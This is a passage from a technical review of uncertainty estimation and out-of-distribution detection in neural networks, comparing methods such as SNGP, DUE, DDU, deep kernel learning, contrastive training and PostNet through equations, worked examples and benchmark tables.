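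These were the constants in the crescents experiment described earlier. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi chose them by searching for the highest accuracy and then preferring the largest α, because a larger α should make the region of certainty tighter. This method requires no OOD examples.

The guarantee requires an optimisation for every prediction, and a single iteration takes roughly ten times as much computation as a pass through an ordinary network. The optimisation must also stop after finitely many steps. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi prove how the upper bound behaves when it does, but they have only experimental support for the lower bound.

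The basic design is also limited to gradients of convex functions, which excludes, for example, a rotation by 90 degrees. It has as many outputs as inputs, and if a later layer reduces that number, distinct inputs can again receive the same features. A variant applies the guarantee only to selected input variables, which makes it faster and more flexible. It suits problems where the designer knows which variables must matter, but that choice is much harder for photographs.

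## Gaussian process and Gaussian density outputs (2021)

Two methods from 2021 keep SNGP's spectral normalization but replace its output layer. DUE (Deterministic Uncertainty Estimation) uses a different approximation to a Gaussian process, and DDU (Deep Deterministic Uncertainty) fits Gaussian distributions to the features of an ordinary softmax classifier. Both papers attribute good OOD detection to the constrained feature extractor, but their experiments suggest that much of it comes from the output layer and the network's architecture.

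### Deep kernel learning

An RBF kernel works poorly on raw images because pixel distance is a poor measure of similarity in content. Deep kernel learning, like SNGP, applies the kernel to learned features instead. The feature extractor's weights become kernel parameters, and training adjusts them together with the length scale. According to *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk, 2021), Salakhutdinov and Hinton put a Gaussian process on top of a pre-trained network in 2007, and later researchers trained the network and the Gaussian process together.

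SNGP trains its features with an ordinary classification loss. Deep kernel learning instead maximizes the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the training labels averaged over all the functions that the Gaussian process allows. For a regression task with N examples, this is equivalent to minimizing

L = log|K + σ²I| + yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

Here K is the N × N matrix of kernel values between training inputs, y holds the labels, and σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels. The second term measures data fit and is small if inputs that are similar under the kernel have similar labels. The first term is a complexity penalty, which is large if the inputs are unrelated under the kernel, because the Gaussian process then allows many different functions. Many researchers expected this penalty to prevent overfitting automatically.

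### The log-determinant argument

Ober and colleagues argue that with a flexible feature extractor, the penalty can instead cause overfitting. Van Amersfoort and colleagues extend this argument to feature collapse in their 2021 paper on DUE. An example with two training points, not taken from either paper, shows the mechanism. If the kernel value between the points is k and the noise variance is 0.1, the matrix K + σ²I has 1.1 on its diagonal and k elsewhere, so its determinant is 1.21 − k². The log determinant falls from 0.19 when the features are far apart (k = 0) to −1.47 when they nearly coincide (k = 0.99), so moving the features together lowers the penalty.

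The data-fit term might be expected to resist this, but Ober and colleagues prove that it ends up at the same value for every kernel. Their proof uses the signal variance v, a trainable number that multiplies the whole kernel. With r for the ratio of the noise variance to v, the loss becomes

L = N log v + log|K + rI| + (1/v) yᵀ(K + rI)⁻¹y

Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives v = (1/N) yᵀ(K + rI)⁻¹y, which makes the last term equal N. Ober and colleagues conclude that any difference between trained kernels must come from the first two terms. They argue that v cannot shrink much, so the main way to lower the loss is to reduce log|K + rI| by making the training points more alike.

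Wilson, Hu and colleagues, who introduced deep kernel learning under that name in 2016, dispute this last step in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (2025). They point out that the best v depends on both the labels and the kernel, so N log v is itself a data-fit term. They also note that the argument would apply to an ordinary Gaussian process, where a longer length scale makes all inputs more alike. Training would then always produce very long length scales and nearly straight lines, which does not happen in practice.

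The two-point case partly supports both sides. In the table, r = 0.1 and the two points have either equal labels (1 and 1) or opposite labels (1 and −1).

| | Far apart, k = 0 | Close, equal labels | Close, opposite labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| log\|K + rI\| | 0.19 | −1.47 | −1.47 |
| 2 log v | −0.19 | −1.47 | 4.41 |
| Sum | 0.00 | −2.94 | 2.94 |

Merging two points lowers the log determinant by the same amount whatever their labels are, but if the labels are opposite, v rises enough to increase the total loss. The objective therefore favors merging points only when their labels agree. In a classification task, that would encourage concentration within each class, not the merging of all classes.

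### What the proof covers

Van Amersfoort and colleagues give what they call an informal proof that the marginal likelihood can grow without limit if the feature extractor can move data points arbitrarily close together. They add that a real network's limited capacity keeps the likelihood finite. Unlimited growth also requires the noise to approach zero. With the noise variance r fixed at 0.1, the log determinant for two points cannot fall below −1.56, even if their features coincide. The points must also have the same label, because with opposite labels, moving them together as the noise approaches zero makes the loss infinitely large.

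The proof covers only training points. K contains no OOD inputs, so moving their features does not change the loss. The paper's abstract goes further than the proof and states that the objective pushes "far-away" points onto the features of training points. In the earlier two-variable example, dropping x2 lowers the loss by making the training points of each class more alike, and the collapse of (1, 1000) is a side effect. An extractor that kept (1, 1000) far away could reach the same loss.

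The argument is also less direct for classification, where the marginal likelihood has no exact formula. Training instead maximizes a lower bound on it, equal to a data-fit term minus a complexity penalty. That penalty also contains a log determinant, but Ober and colleagues note that its kernel matrix is computed on inducing points, a small set of trainable points that stand in for the training data. Van Amersfoort and colleagues reply that the bound approaches the true marginal likelihood when there are enough inducing points, but they used only ten for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10.

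### Evidence of overfitting

Ober and colleagues tested their explanation on a one-dimensional regression task with 200 points. Deep kernel learning produced a jagged curve and overfitted more than the same network trained without a Gaussian process. Its kernel made nearly all inputs almost perfectly correlated. Training runs with less correlation ended with a lower marginal likelihood, so the objective favored excessive correlation here, despite the gap in the theoretical argument.

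On larger tasks, a better objective often came with worse predictions. One experiment used a pre-trained network to estimate people's ages from photographs. Raising the batch size from 100 to 200 photographs improved the bound on the marginal likelihood from 1.03 to 1.43 per example. The average log-likelihood on test photographs fell from −4.74 to −10.43, although the age estimates became slightly more accurate. Ober and colleagues conclude that deep kernel learning works in practice mainly because the randomness of small batches limits overfitting. In the one-dimensional task, averaging over many plausible settings of the network's weights, instead of choosing one, also removed the problem.

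These experiments test predictions on inputs similar to the training data. Van Amersfoort and colleagues observe that such tests do little to detect feature collapse, because a model can predict well on ordinary test data and still be confident about OOD inputs.

### How DUE works

DUE builds on GPDNN, an earlier deep kernel method that reduces the features to 25 values before the Gaussian process. Van Amersfoort and colleagues removed this reduction because it makes collapse more likely. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the Gaussian process receives all 640 features of a wide residual network.

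Each inducing point has a trainable location in feature space and a trainable normal distribution for each class score there. The Gaussian process predicts scores elsewhere from these points instead of from all the training examples. With m inducing points and N training examples, the main computation takes on the order of m²N operations instead of N³. For ten inducing points and 50,000 images, that is about 5 million operations instead of 10¹⁴.

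Training has four parts:

1. The network computes the features of 1,000 random training images. A clustering algorithm, k-means, divides them into m groups, and the group centers become the initial inducing points.

2. The average distance between pairs of these features becomes the initial length scale. At that distance an RBF kernel equals 0.61, so the kernel starts out able to distinguish near from far. If the length scale were much too small or too large, almost all kernel values would be close to 0 or 1.

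3. Spectral normalization limits the weights at every step.

4. Gradient descent trains the network, the inducing points and the kernel together, by maximizing the lower bound on the marginal likelihood.

To classify an input, DUE draws 32 samples of its class scores, applies the softmax to each and averages the probabilities. The uncertainty score is the entropy of this average, −Σ p log p, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. The sampling takes little compute because the image passes through the network only once. Ten inducing points were enough for CIFAR-10, giving 95.6% accuracy, compared with 95.5% for a thousand. A pass through the training data took 107 seconds, compared with 103 for a softmax network.

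DUE also applies spectral normalization to batch normalization layers, which SNGP leaves unconstrained. Batch normalization multiplies differences in channel i by |γ_i| / √(variance_i), where γ_i is the trainable scale. The layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest of these factors. In 15 wide residual networks trained without spectral normalization, van Amersfoort and colleagues found constants up to about 12, and 95% of the channel factors exceeded 1. DUE reduces γ_i where necessary to keep the constant below the chosen limit.

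This closes one of the gaps between theory and practice in SNGP, but only for the upper bound. On CIFAR-10, the limit was 3, the lowest value that did not noticeably reduce accuracy, but this is still too high for the residual-block guarantee. The paper also acknowledges that the network's downsampling layers are not bi-Lipschitz.

### Random features and false confidence

The argument for inducing points is that SNGP's output layer can produce false confidence even when the features have not collapsed. Liu and colleagues approximate the Gaussian process with a fixed number D of random cosines, so every input becomes a vector φ(x) with D values and a length of about 1. Each training example lowers the variance of the scores along its own vector. With enough examples, these vectors cover all D directions, so the variance falls even for inputs far from the data.

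For example, suppose the training examples add, on average, at least 0.0001 each to the inverse covariance matrix in every direction. With N examples, the variance of any input's score is then at most 1/(1 + 0.0001N). This bound is 0.91 for 1,000 examples and 0.01 for a million, however unfamiliar the input is. An exact Gaussian process with an RBF kernel avoids this problem because it is not confined to a fixed number of directions.

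*Batched Large-scale Bayesian Optimization in High-dimensional Spaces* (2017) calls this effect variance starvation. With 1,000 random features, the uncertainty estimates were reasonable for 100 observations, worse for 1,000, and worse still for 5,000. *Efficiently Sampling Functions from Gaussian Process Posteriors* (2020) found visible errors away from the data with 2,000 features and 1,000 observations. It explains that random cosines suit functions that vary in the same way everywhere, whereas a Gaussian process fitted to data has low uncertainty in some places and high uncertainty in others. According to *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024), a good approximation often needs many more features than observations.

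Van Amersfoort and colleagues demonstrated the problem on one-dimensional data with a gap in the middle. SNGP's uncertainty in the gap was very high after training on 1,000 points, but after a million points it was as low there as on the data. DUE's uncertainty in the gap was similar for both training set sizes. SNGP's image experiments used 1,024 cosines and 50,000 training images, so the same problem could occur there. However, confidently classified images lower the variance much less than ambiguous ones, which slows the effect.

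### DUE on photographs and house numbers

To measure the effect of the constraint, van Amersfoort and colleagues trained two deep kernel methods on CIFAR-10 with and without it, then tested them on house numbers as OOD inputs. With the constraint, the AUROC of SV-DKL, which arranges its inducing points on a grid, rose from 0.498 to 0.959. The AUROC of GPDNN, which is essentially DUE when given DUE's constraint and training procedure, rose from 0.876 to 0.958.

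The comparison changed the architecture along with the constraint. The unconstrained feature extractor was VGG-19, which has no residual connections, and the constrained one was a wide residual network. The constrained networks were also about two percentage points more accurate. The comparison did not include a wide residual network without spectral normalization, which would have separated the effects of architecture and constraint. The output layer also mattered. GPDNN and SV-DKL were almost equally accurate with VGG-19, but their AUROCs differed by 0.378.

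A second comparison used the same wide residual architecture for every method. The table gives averages and standard errors over five runs.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Relative runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 96.2% | 0.932 ± 0.008 | 1 |
| DUQ | 94.9% | 0.940 ± 0.003 | 3.5 |
| SNGP | 96.0% | 0.940 ± 0.006 | 1 |
| SV-DKL with constraint | 95.7% | 0.959 ± 0.001 | 2 |
| DUE | 95.6% | 0.958 ± 0.005 | 1 |
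| Ensemble of 5 | 96.6% | 0.967 ± 0.005 | 5 |

An ordinary softmax network with this architecture reached 0.932, so DUE's gain over softmax was 0.026, far less than the first comparison suggests. DUQ's gain was only 0.008. DUE also beat SNGP, and van Amersfoort and colleagues attribute this to the inducing points. But in the journal version of their paper, Liu and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.960 for SNGP on the same pair of datasets, also with a wide residual network. The difference between DUE and SNGP may therefore depend on how each group trained SNGP.

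DUE can also handle regression, unlike DUQ, whose loss is based on a yes-or-no prediction for each class. In one test, DUE used data from the Infant Health and Development Program to predict how much each of about 750 people would benefit from a treatment. Its average error on the remaining cases was 0.91 when an expert took over a random 10%, and 0.48 when the expert took over the 10% with the highest uncertainty. For an ensemble of five networks, the error fell from 1.14 to 0.76. DUE's uncertainty therefore identified cases it predicted badly, but the test did not include a version of DUE without spectral normalization, so it cannot show that spectral normalization was responsible.

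Later researchers have accepted this explanation and adopted the same solution. *Meta-Learning Theory-Informed Inductive Biases using Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes* (2025) describes feature collapse as a notorious tendency of these models. *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026) uses a residual network with spectral normalization to prevent it.

### DDU and Gaussian densities

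Mukhoti and colleagues asked whether a constrained network needs a special output layer during training at all. DDU trains an ordinary softmax classifier with spectral normalization. After training, it computes the mean μ_c and covariance matrix Σ_c of each class's training features, along with the share π_c of training examples in the class. The density of a feature vector z is then

q(z) = Σ_c π_c N(z; μ_c, Σ_c)

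where N is the density of a normal distribution. A low q(z) means that the features are far from every class, relative to how much each class varies in that direction. The logarithm of each class's density contains minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance, so DDU is a distance-based detector. Fitting it takes one pass through the training data and no OOD examples.

The density is fitted after training, so it does not affect the features and cannot encourage collapse as a distance-based loss can. Fitting it requires enough data to estimate the covariances. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, too few to determine a 640 × 640 covariance matrix without some extra assumption.

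Mukhoti and colleagues also changed the residual network to make it more sensitive to changes in its input. Where the network halves an image's resolution, the usual shortcut keeps only one pixel of every 2 × 2 block, while DDU averages all four. DDU also replaces ReLU units with leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative values by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero, so changes in those values still reach the next layer.

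### Separating ambiguous from unfamiliar inputs

DUQ gives a low score to both an ambiguous digit and an unfamiliar object. DDU tells them apart by first checking the density and flagging the input as OOD if the density is low. If the density is high, DDU uses the softmax entropy to determine whether the input is ambiguous.

Softmax entropy alone is not enough to detect unfamiliar inputs, and Mukhoti and colleagues use ensembles to explain why. The entropy of an ensemble's averaged prediction is the average entropy of its members plus a term for their disagreement. Suppose two networks both give an ambiguous digit a 50% probability of being a 3 and a 50% probability of being an 8. Each prediction has an entropy of 0.69, and so does their average. For an unfamiliar picture, one network might give a 3 a probability of 100% while the other gives an 8 a probability of 100%. The average prediction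 and its entropy are the same as before, but each network's entropy is zero. A single network can therefore have zero softmax entropy on an input where the members of an ensemble would disagree.

Dirty-MNIST, created to test the separation, mixes ordinary MNIST digits with an equal number of artificial digits that each have several plausible labels. The OOD inputs were clothing images from FashionMNIST.

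| Network | AUROC, softmax entropy | AUROC, feature density |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.842 | 0.714 |
| VGG-16 | 0.840 | 0.890 |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalization | 0.830 | 0.999 |

Softmax entropy did not reliably separate ambiguous digits from clothing in any of the three networks. Feature density separated them almost perfectly in the ResNet but much less well in LeNet and VGG-16. Mukhoti and colleagues attribute this to feature collapse in those two networks, which have neither residual connections nor spectral normalization. They note that if the densities of familiar and OOD inputs do not overlap, no collapse has occurred between them, but that overlap can have causes other than collapse.

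The distinction matters when selecting examples for people to label. In one experiment, the candidates were 1,000 ordinary digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. A classifier trained on examples selected by DDU's density reached 70% accuracy after 240 labels, while one trained on examples selected by softmax entropy never exceeded about 50%. Selecting by entropy favors ambiguous digits, whose labels do little to improve the network.

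The softmax layer is still used for classification. On CIFAR-10, predicting classes from the Gaussians was nearly as accurate as using softmax, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 4.1 percentage points instead of 2.2. Mukhoti and colleagues show that the Gaussians that best describe the features do not necessarily give the best class probabilities.

### What the ablations separate

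DDU's CIFAR-10 experiments compare a wide residual network with and without spectral normalization, a comparison missing from the DUE paper. The table gives AUROC for three OOD sets, averaged over 25 runs. Tiny ImageNet contains small photographs of 200 classes.

| Network and score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide residual, softmax entropy | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
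| Wide residual, density | 0.961 | 0.909 | 0.906 |
| Wide residual with spectral normalization, softmax entropy | 0.941 | 0.900 | 0.891 |
| Wide residual with spectral normalization, density (DDU) | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| VGG-16, density | 0.893 | 0.866 | 0.868 |
| VGG-16 with spectral normalization, density | 0.896 | 0.864 | 0.866 |

In the wide residual network, spectral normalization raised the density's AUROC by 0.018 on house numbers and by about 0.004 on the other two sets. Without spectral normalization, switching from softmax entropy to density raised AUROC by between 0.015 and 0.022. The unconstrained network scored 0.961 on house numbers, slightly above DUE's 0.958 in the other paper. The output layers differ, but this suggests that much of the improvement in the DUE paper's first comparison came from replacing VGG-19 rather than from the constraint.

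In the same study, DUQ reached 0.937 on house numbers and SNGP reached 0.940. The density of an unconstrained network beat both, so a detector can do well on this test without a distance-based loss. An ensemble of five networks reached 0.977 on house numbers, slightly below DDU, but it beat DDU on CIFAR-100 with 0.921.

Results for networks trained on CIFAR-100 were less consistent. Spectral normalization left the density's AUROC on house numbers unchanged at 0.875 but raised it from 0.781 to 0.831 on Tiny ImageNet. Without spectral normalization, the density did worse on Tiny ImageNet than softmax entropy, which scored 0.815.

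Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that sensitivity, which they attribute to residual connections, matters more than the smoothness from spectral normalization. The results fit this view, but VGG-16 differs from the wide residual network in more than its lack of residual connections, and is also about two percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10. A clean test would add residual connections to a network and change nothing else. Residual connections alone do not guarantee sensitivity. In *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025) later fitted such outputs to earlier layers without retraining the network.

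A harder test measured how well networks trained on ImageNet could detect OOD images from ImageNet-O, which show objects outside the training classes and were chosen because a standard classifier labels them confidently. Softmax entropy did about as well as guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.51 for a ResNet-50. DDU reached 0.594 with the ResNet-50 and 0.632 with a wider ResNet, but only 0.517 with VGG-16. The architectures ranked in the same order as on CIFAR-10. Even the best network often gave OOD images features as typical as those of the training classes.

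## Making features keep information about the input (2018 to 2024)

SNGP, DUE and DDU all tie distances between features to pixel distances, which are a poor guide to how much two images differ in content. If a CIFAR-10 image has pixel values between 0 and 1, brightening every value by 0.1 gives an image at a distance of 5.5 from the original. Changing every value in a 5 × 5 pixel patch by 0.5 gives a distance of only 4.3, even if the patch now shows a different object. Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, remark that pixel distance can only identify images that are nearly the same.

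In their 2022 survey, Postels and colleagues describe an alternative remedy called informative representations, in which the network should keep more information about the input than the labels require, with no rule about how far apart the features must be. These methods either train the network on an additional objective that label information alone would not satisfy, or use layers that cannot discard information. More recently, *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) also argues that features should capture as much as possible about the data distribution, not only what helps classification.

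### Reconstructing the input

Postels, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations*, attach a decoder D to the features and train it to reproduce the input. The method later became known as MIR. Its loss is

L = L_class + λ · MSE(x, D(f(x)))

where L_class is the ordinary classification loss and MSE is the mean squared difference between the input and its reconstruction. The decoder mirrors the feature extractor, so it adds considerable computation during training, but MIR discards it afterwards. Like DDU, MIR scores an input by its density under Gaussians fitted to the training features, but it fits several to each predicted class.

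In the earlier two-variable example, the best reconstruction from constant features is the mean, which gives an error of 1. The error falls to 0.5 if the features keep only x1, and to zero if they keep both variables. Dropping x2 therefore adds 0.5λ to the loss, whereas it added nothing under the classification loss alone.

Two papers use the same reasoning against the trivial solution of constant features. *RECTOR* (2026) notes that such features leave a reconstruction error equal to the variance of the input, and that any information about the input can reduce this error. *Re-JEPA* (2026), which works with electrical signals from muscles, analyzes how reconstruction constrains complete collapse. It distinguishes complete collapse from partial losses, such as the loss of local detail, which are closer to the usually partial feature collapse in a classifier.

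How well the decoder protects against partial collapse depends on how much a property varies in the training data. If x2 had a standard deviation of 0.01 instead of 1, dropping it would add only 0.00005λ to the loss, even though an input with x2 = 1000 would be even more abnormal. The mean squared error is also a squared pixel distance, so preserving a large background reduces it more than preserving a small object. MIR therefore still has part of the problem it was meant to avoid.

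Postels and colleagues tested MIR on two tasks. In the first, they trained a small fully connected network on MNIST and used FashionMNIST as OOD inputs. In the second, they trained a ResNet-18 on house numbers and used STL-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, as OOD inputs. Without the decoder, the AUROC was 0.811 on the first task and 0.951 on the second. It rose with λ on both tasks, and small values of λ raised it without noticeably reducing accuracy. The paper plots the increase but doesn't give the numbers.

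Using an earlier layer may work as well on these tasks. Without a decoder, the density of the first layer's activations gave an AUROC of 0.975 on FashionMNIST and 0.999 on STL-10, compared with 0.896 and 0.982 for an ensemble of ten networks.

It is also unclear how large λ should be. When Postels and colleagues rotated the MNIST digits, networks with different λ lost accuracy at the same rate, but those with a larger λ assigned higher uncertainty to the rotated digits. Accuracy therefore can't show which λ is best. A high λ might help the network detect images of clothing but also make it reject slightly tilted digits that it still classifies correctly.

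*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) concludes that reconstruction cannot prevent feature collapse. In its toy examples, some features that did not help classification collapsed completely despite the reconstruction term. The term slightly improved OOD detection on simple tasks such as MNIST.

### Telling individual images apart

Contrastive training asks the network to recognize each training image among many others. Winkens and colleagues use a version called SimCLR. It makes two altered copies of every image in a batch, for example by cropping them or changing their colors. A small additional network turns the features of each copy into a vector of 128 values, the embedding. The loss for an embedding u, whose partner is u⁺, is

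L_con = −log [exp(sim(u, u⁺)/τ) / Σ_v exp(sim(u, v)/τ)]

Here sim is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, and τ is a positive constant. The sum runs over u⁺ and the embeddings of both copies of every other image in the batch. The loss is low when u points in nearly the same direction as u⁺ and in a different direction from all the other embeddings in the sum.

With 2,048 images in a batch, u has 4,095 possible partners. If all embeddings were equal, the loss would be log 4,095, or 8.3. If instead the embeddings coincided within each of ten equally common classes, and the other classes contributed almost nothing to the sum, the loss would still be about 6.0, because some 400 candidates would match u equally well. To lower it further, the network must distinguish between images of the same class, which a classification loss does not reward.

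Winkens and colleagues illustrate this with a two-variable example similar to the one used here. An ordinary classifier became insensitive to x2, while contrastive training kept the features sensitive to both variables.

The result of contrastive training depends on which alterations the designer chooses. If the two copies of each point had different random values of x2, the network would have to ignore x2 to match them. Color changes likewise make a network less sensitive to color, which is harmful if OOD inputs are distinguished by unusual color. The designer therefore has to choose alterations instead of a distance, which may be easier but also requires knowing which differences matter.

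In the main experiment, the network trained with the contrastive loss alone for 1,000 passes through the data, then with both the contrastive and classification losses for another 100 passes on CIFAR-10 or 200 on CIFAR-100. The classification loss included label smoothing, which sets the target probability of the correct class slightly below 100% and makes the features of each class cluster more tightly. The OOD score was the density under the best-fitting class Gaussian. The table gives AUROC, with the training data first in each column heading.

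| Training | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, house numbers | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither addition | 0.811 | 0.967 | 0.639 |
| Only one of the two | 0.908 to 0.909 | 0.988 to 0.992 | 0.721 to 0.741 |
| Label smoothing and contrastive training | 0.929 | 0.995 | 0.783 |

With CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, contrastive training therefore added about 0.02 to a network with label smoothing, much less than the total gain of 0.118. Label smoothing alone helped about as much, even though it tightens the clusters. This is further evidence that within-class concentration does not necessarily harm detection.

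The variation between training runs supports the information argument more directly. Winkens and colleagues ranked each OOD image against the in-distribution test images and compared its percentile rank across five runs. For CIFAR-100 images, the standard deviation averaged 20.7 points without the two additions and 10.6 with both. They attribute the variation to an ordinary classifier learning features useful for OOD detection only by chance, so different runs miss different images. Even with both additions, the network could not tell pickup trucks and buses from the cars and trucks in its training data.

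The method requires a lot of computation. Besides long training and large batches, it used a ResNet-50 at three times the usual width, with 6,144 features, because a network needs more capacity to store the extra information. A later comparison with a smaller network was less favorable. *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2022) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and averaged AUROC over five OOD sets. Combining SimCLR with a classification loss gave 0.910, while the energy score, which uses the class scores of an ordinary classifier, gave 0.931. SSD+, a contrastive method that also uses the labels to pull images of the same class together, reached 0.974. This suggests that keeping differences within each class is not the main reason contrastive training works.

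### A density for each class

The Posterior Network, or PostNet, of Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, learns the features together with a probability density for each class. The densities come from normalizing flows, which are invertible networks that turn a simple distribution into a more flexible one. PostNet multiplies the density of the features z by the number N_c of training examples in the class:

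β_c = N_c · p(z | c)

It treats β_c as a number of imagined observations of class c, adds 1 to it for every class, and divides each result by their sum to get class probabilities. For example, suppose each of ten classes has 5,000 training examples. If the density is 0.1 for one class and almost zero for the others, that class has a count of 5,000 × 0.1 + 1 = 501, the others have counts of about 1, and its probability is about 0.98. If all densities are near zero, every class gets a probability of about 0.1. Each density integrates to 1, so a density that is high near the training features must be low elsewhere.

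The counts also define a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities, which is narrow when the counts are large. The loss is

L = E[−log p_y] − w · H

where p_y is the probability of the correct class, the average E is over the Dirichlet distribution, and H is the distribution's entropy, a measure of its spread. Charpentier and colleagues set the weight w to 10⁻⁵. They do not present the entropy term as a remedy for feature collapse. That is the interpretation of Postels and colleagues, who reason that the entropy is highest when all the densities are zero, so the term rewards features that spread out and therefore carry more information.

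A short calculation, not from either paper, suggests that this reward is weak. Suppose an example belongs to one of ten classes and has a count of A for its own class and 1 for each of the others. For large A, the first term of the loss is about 9/A and the entropy is about −9 log A plus a constant. The loss is then lowest at A = 1/w, so with w = 10⁻⁵ the entropy term does not stop the count from growing until it reaches about 100,000. More spread also does not mean more information, because an extractor that drops x2 can spread its features further by multiplying x1 by a larger number. PostNet limits such rescaling with batch normalization after the encoder, but that does not recover x2.

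The ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, suggest that PostNet's OOD detection comes from the density rather than the entropy term. Charpentier and colleagues used a dataset that describes the state of an electric drive by 49 measurements and held out two of its eleven classes as OOD inputs. PostNet detected them with an AUPR of 0.887. Replacing its loss with ordinary cross-entropy lowered this to 0.826, while removing the flows lowered it to 0.312. Removing the flows also reduced accuracy from 98.0% to 55.4%, so the damage was not limited to OOD detection. No ablation removed the entropy term alone, but Charpentier and colleagues report that its weight made little difference.

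On CIFAR-10 with house numbers as OOD inputs, PostNet had an AUPR of 0.777 with a VGG-16 network, compared with 0.536 for dropout, which averages predictions made with random units switched off. Replacing VGG-16 with a ResNet raised PostNet's accuracy from 84.9% to 87.9% but lowered its AUPR to 0.723.

PostNet's main limitation is the small number of features it can use. Charpentier and colleagues found that too many features reduced performance, and they wanted a low-dimensional space that describes what is relevant to classification. According to Postels and colleagues, PostNet needs ten features or fewer to train stably, which already hurts accuracy on CIFAR-100. Ten features can hold only a small part of what distinguishes one 3,072-value image from another, so PostNet is an odd example of a method that preserves information.

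### Invertible networks

The strictest way to keep information is to build the feature extractor from invertible layers, so that the input can always be recovered. A common design is the coupling layer, which splits its input into two parts, u1 and u2:

v1 = u1

v2 = (u2 + t(u1)) · s(u1)

The functions t and s can be ordinary neural networks, as long as s is never zero. To run the layer backwards, one reads u1 from v1, recomputes t(u1) and s(u1), and obtains u2 = v2 / s(u1) − t(u1). A network of such layers can lose information only in the final classification stage, however many layers it has. It can still lose a great deal there, as Jacobsen and colleagues' invertible classifier did when it ignored most of its final values.

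Invertible extractors must keep the dimension of the input, so every layer carries 3,072 values for a CIFAR-10 image and 150,528 for a color photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. Van Amersfoort and colleagues decided against using them for DUQ partly because of their memory use. Postels and colleagues left them out of their experiments because of the fixed dimension and because training was often unstable.

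### Why keeping information is not enough for a distance score

An invertible extractor can keep all the information about an input and still place two very different inputs almost on top of each other. In the two-variable example, let

f(x1, x2) = (x1, εx2)

for a small positive ε. Dividing the second feature by ε recovers x2 exactly, so the extractor loses nothing. With ε = 10⁻⁶, however, the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1000) have features only 0.001 apart. If the centroid lies at (1, 0) and the length scale is 1, the unfamiliar input gets an RBF score of 0.9999995. A coupling layer can produce this map by making s equal to ε.

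Training may even favor a small ε, because a loss that pulls features towards a centroid falls as x2 contributes less to the distance. The extractor remains invertible for every ε above zero. Fixing the factor by which the network scales volumes, as Abu Zaid and colleagues did in 2025, does not rule out the problem either. The map (1000x1, x2/1000) leaves volumes unchanged but brings the same two inputs to within a distance of 1 of each other.

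To exclude such maps, one has to limit how much the inverse can stretch distances. If the inverse stretches them by a factor of at most M, then

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≥ ‖x − x′‖ / M

which is the lower bound of the bi-Lipschitz condition with L1 = 1/M. A residual block whose learned part stretches distances by less than 1 satisfies this and is also invertible, as Postels and colleagues note. But the bound again refers to pixel distance. An extractor that only keeps information avoids the need to choose an input distance, but a distance-based output layer needs some such choice before it can rely on the features.

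The same reasoning applies to MIR's decoder. If the decoder stretches distances by at most a factor of M and reconstructs two inputs x and x′ to within an error of r, their features must be at least (‖x − x′‖ − 2r)/M apart. MIR does not limit M, and training keeps r small only for images like the training data. For an OOD image, r can be so large that this lower bound is zero or negative and does not guarantee any separation.

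Another option is to use the Mahalanobis distance in the output layer. It rescales each direction, which undoes the factor ε and places (1, 1000) a thousand standard deviations from the center. However, it cannot undo shrinking that varies across the input space. If the second feature is x2/(1 + |x2|), which is also invertible, an x2 of 1,000 becomes 0.999. The training features have a standard deviation of about 0.43 in this direction, so the abnormal input is only 2.3 standard deviations from the center.

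The likelihood of an invertible network does account for this. It multiplies the density of the features by the factor by which the network scales volume around the input, which is about one millionth at x2 = 1000. A detector could therefore use this likelihood instead of a distance, but Winkens and colleagues cite a study in which generative models trained on CIFAR-10 often gave images of house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images.

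Postels and colleagues reported a similar case in an ordinary classifier in 2020. They fitted densities to several layers of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and used images of house numbers as OOD inputs. The density fitted to the first layer, where the least information can have been lost, gave an AUROC of 0.042. The density fitted to the final layer, which has only ten values, gave 0.736.

The first layer distinguished the two kinds of image well, even though its AUROC of 0.042 is far worse than guessing. The density ranked them the wrong way round, so reversing the score would have given 0.958. A likely reason is that house numbers are smoother and vary less than CIFAR-10 pictures, which places their features nearer the center of the fitted distribution.

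### Compressing the training data into a codebook

*A Rate-Distortion View of Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) returns to measuring uncertainty by distance, using a method called the distance-aware bottleneck. Its encoder maps each input to a probability distribution over features instead of a single point. The method also learns a codebook of k such distributions that summarizes the training data, and it treats an input far from all of them as uncertain.

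Training alternates between three steps. It updates the encoder and the classifier, assigns each training input to the codes, and then moves the codes. The share of an input that goes to code i is proportional to

π_i · exp(−a · D_i)

where π_i is the average share of that code over the training set, D_i is the statistical distance from the input's distribution to the code, and a is a constant that sets how strongly the nearest codes dominate. With a = 1 and two equally common codes at distances 1 and 3, the nearer code receives 88% of the input.

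A class can use several codes, so its varied images need not all gather at one centroid. Van Amersfoort and colleagues suspected that gathering them at one centroid encouraged collapse in DUQ. But the codebook is fitted only to the encodings of training inputs, and the three steps do not stop the encoder from giving (1, 1000) the same distribution as (1, 0). If it did, the two inputs would be equally far from every code.

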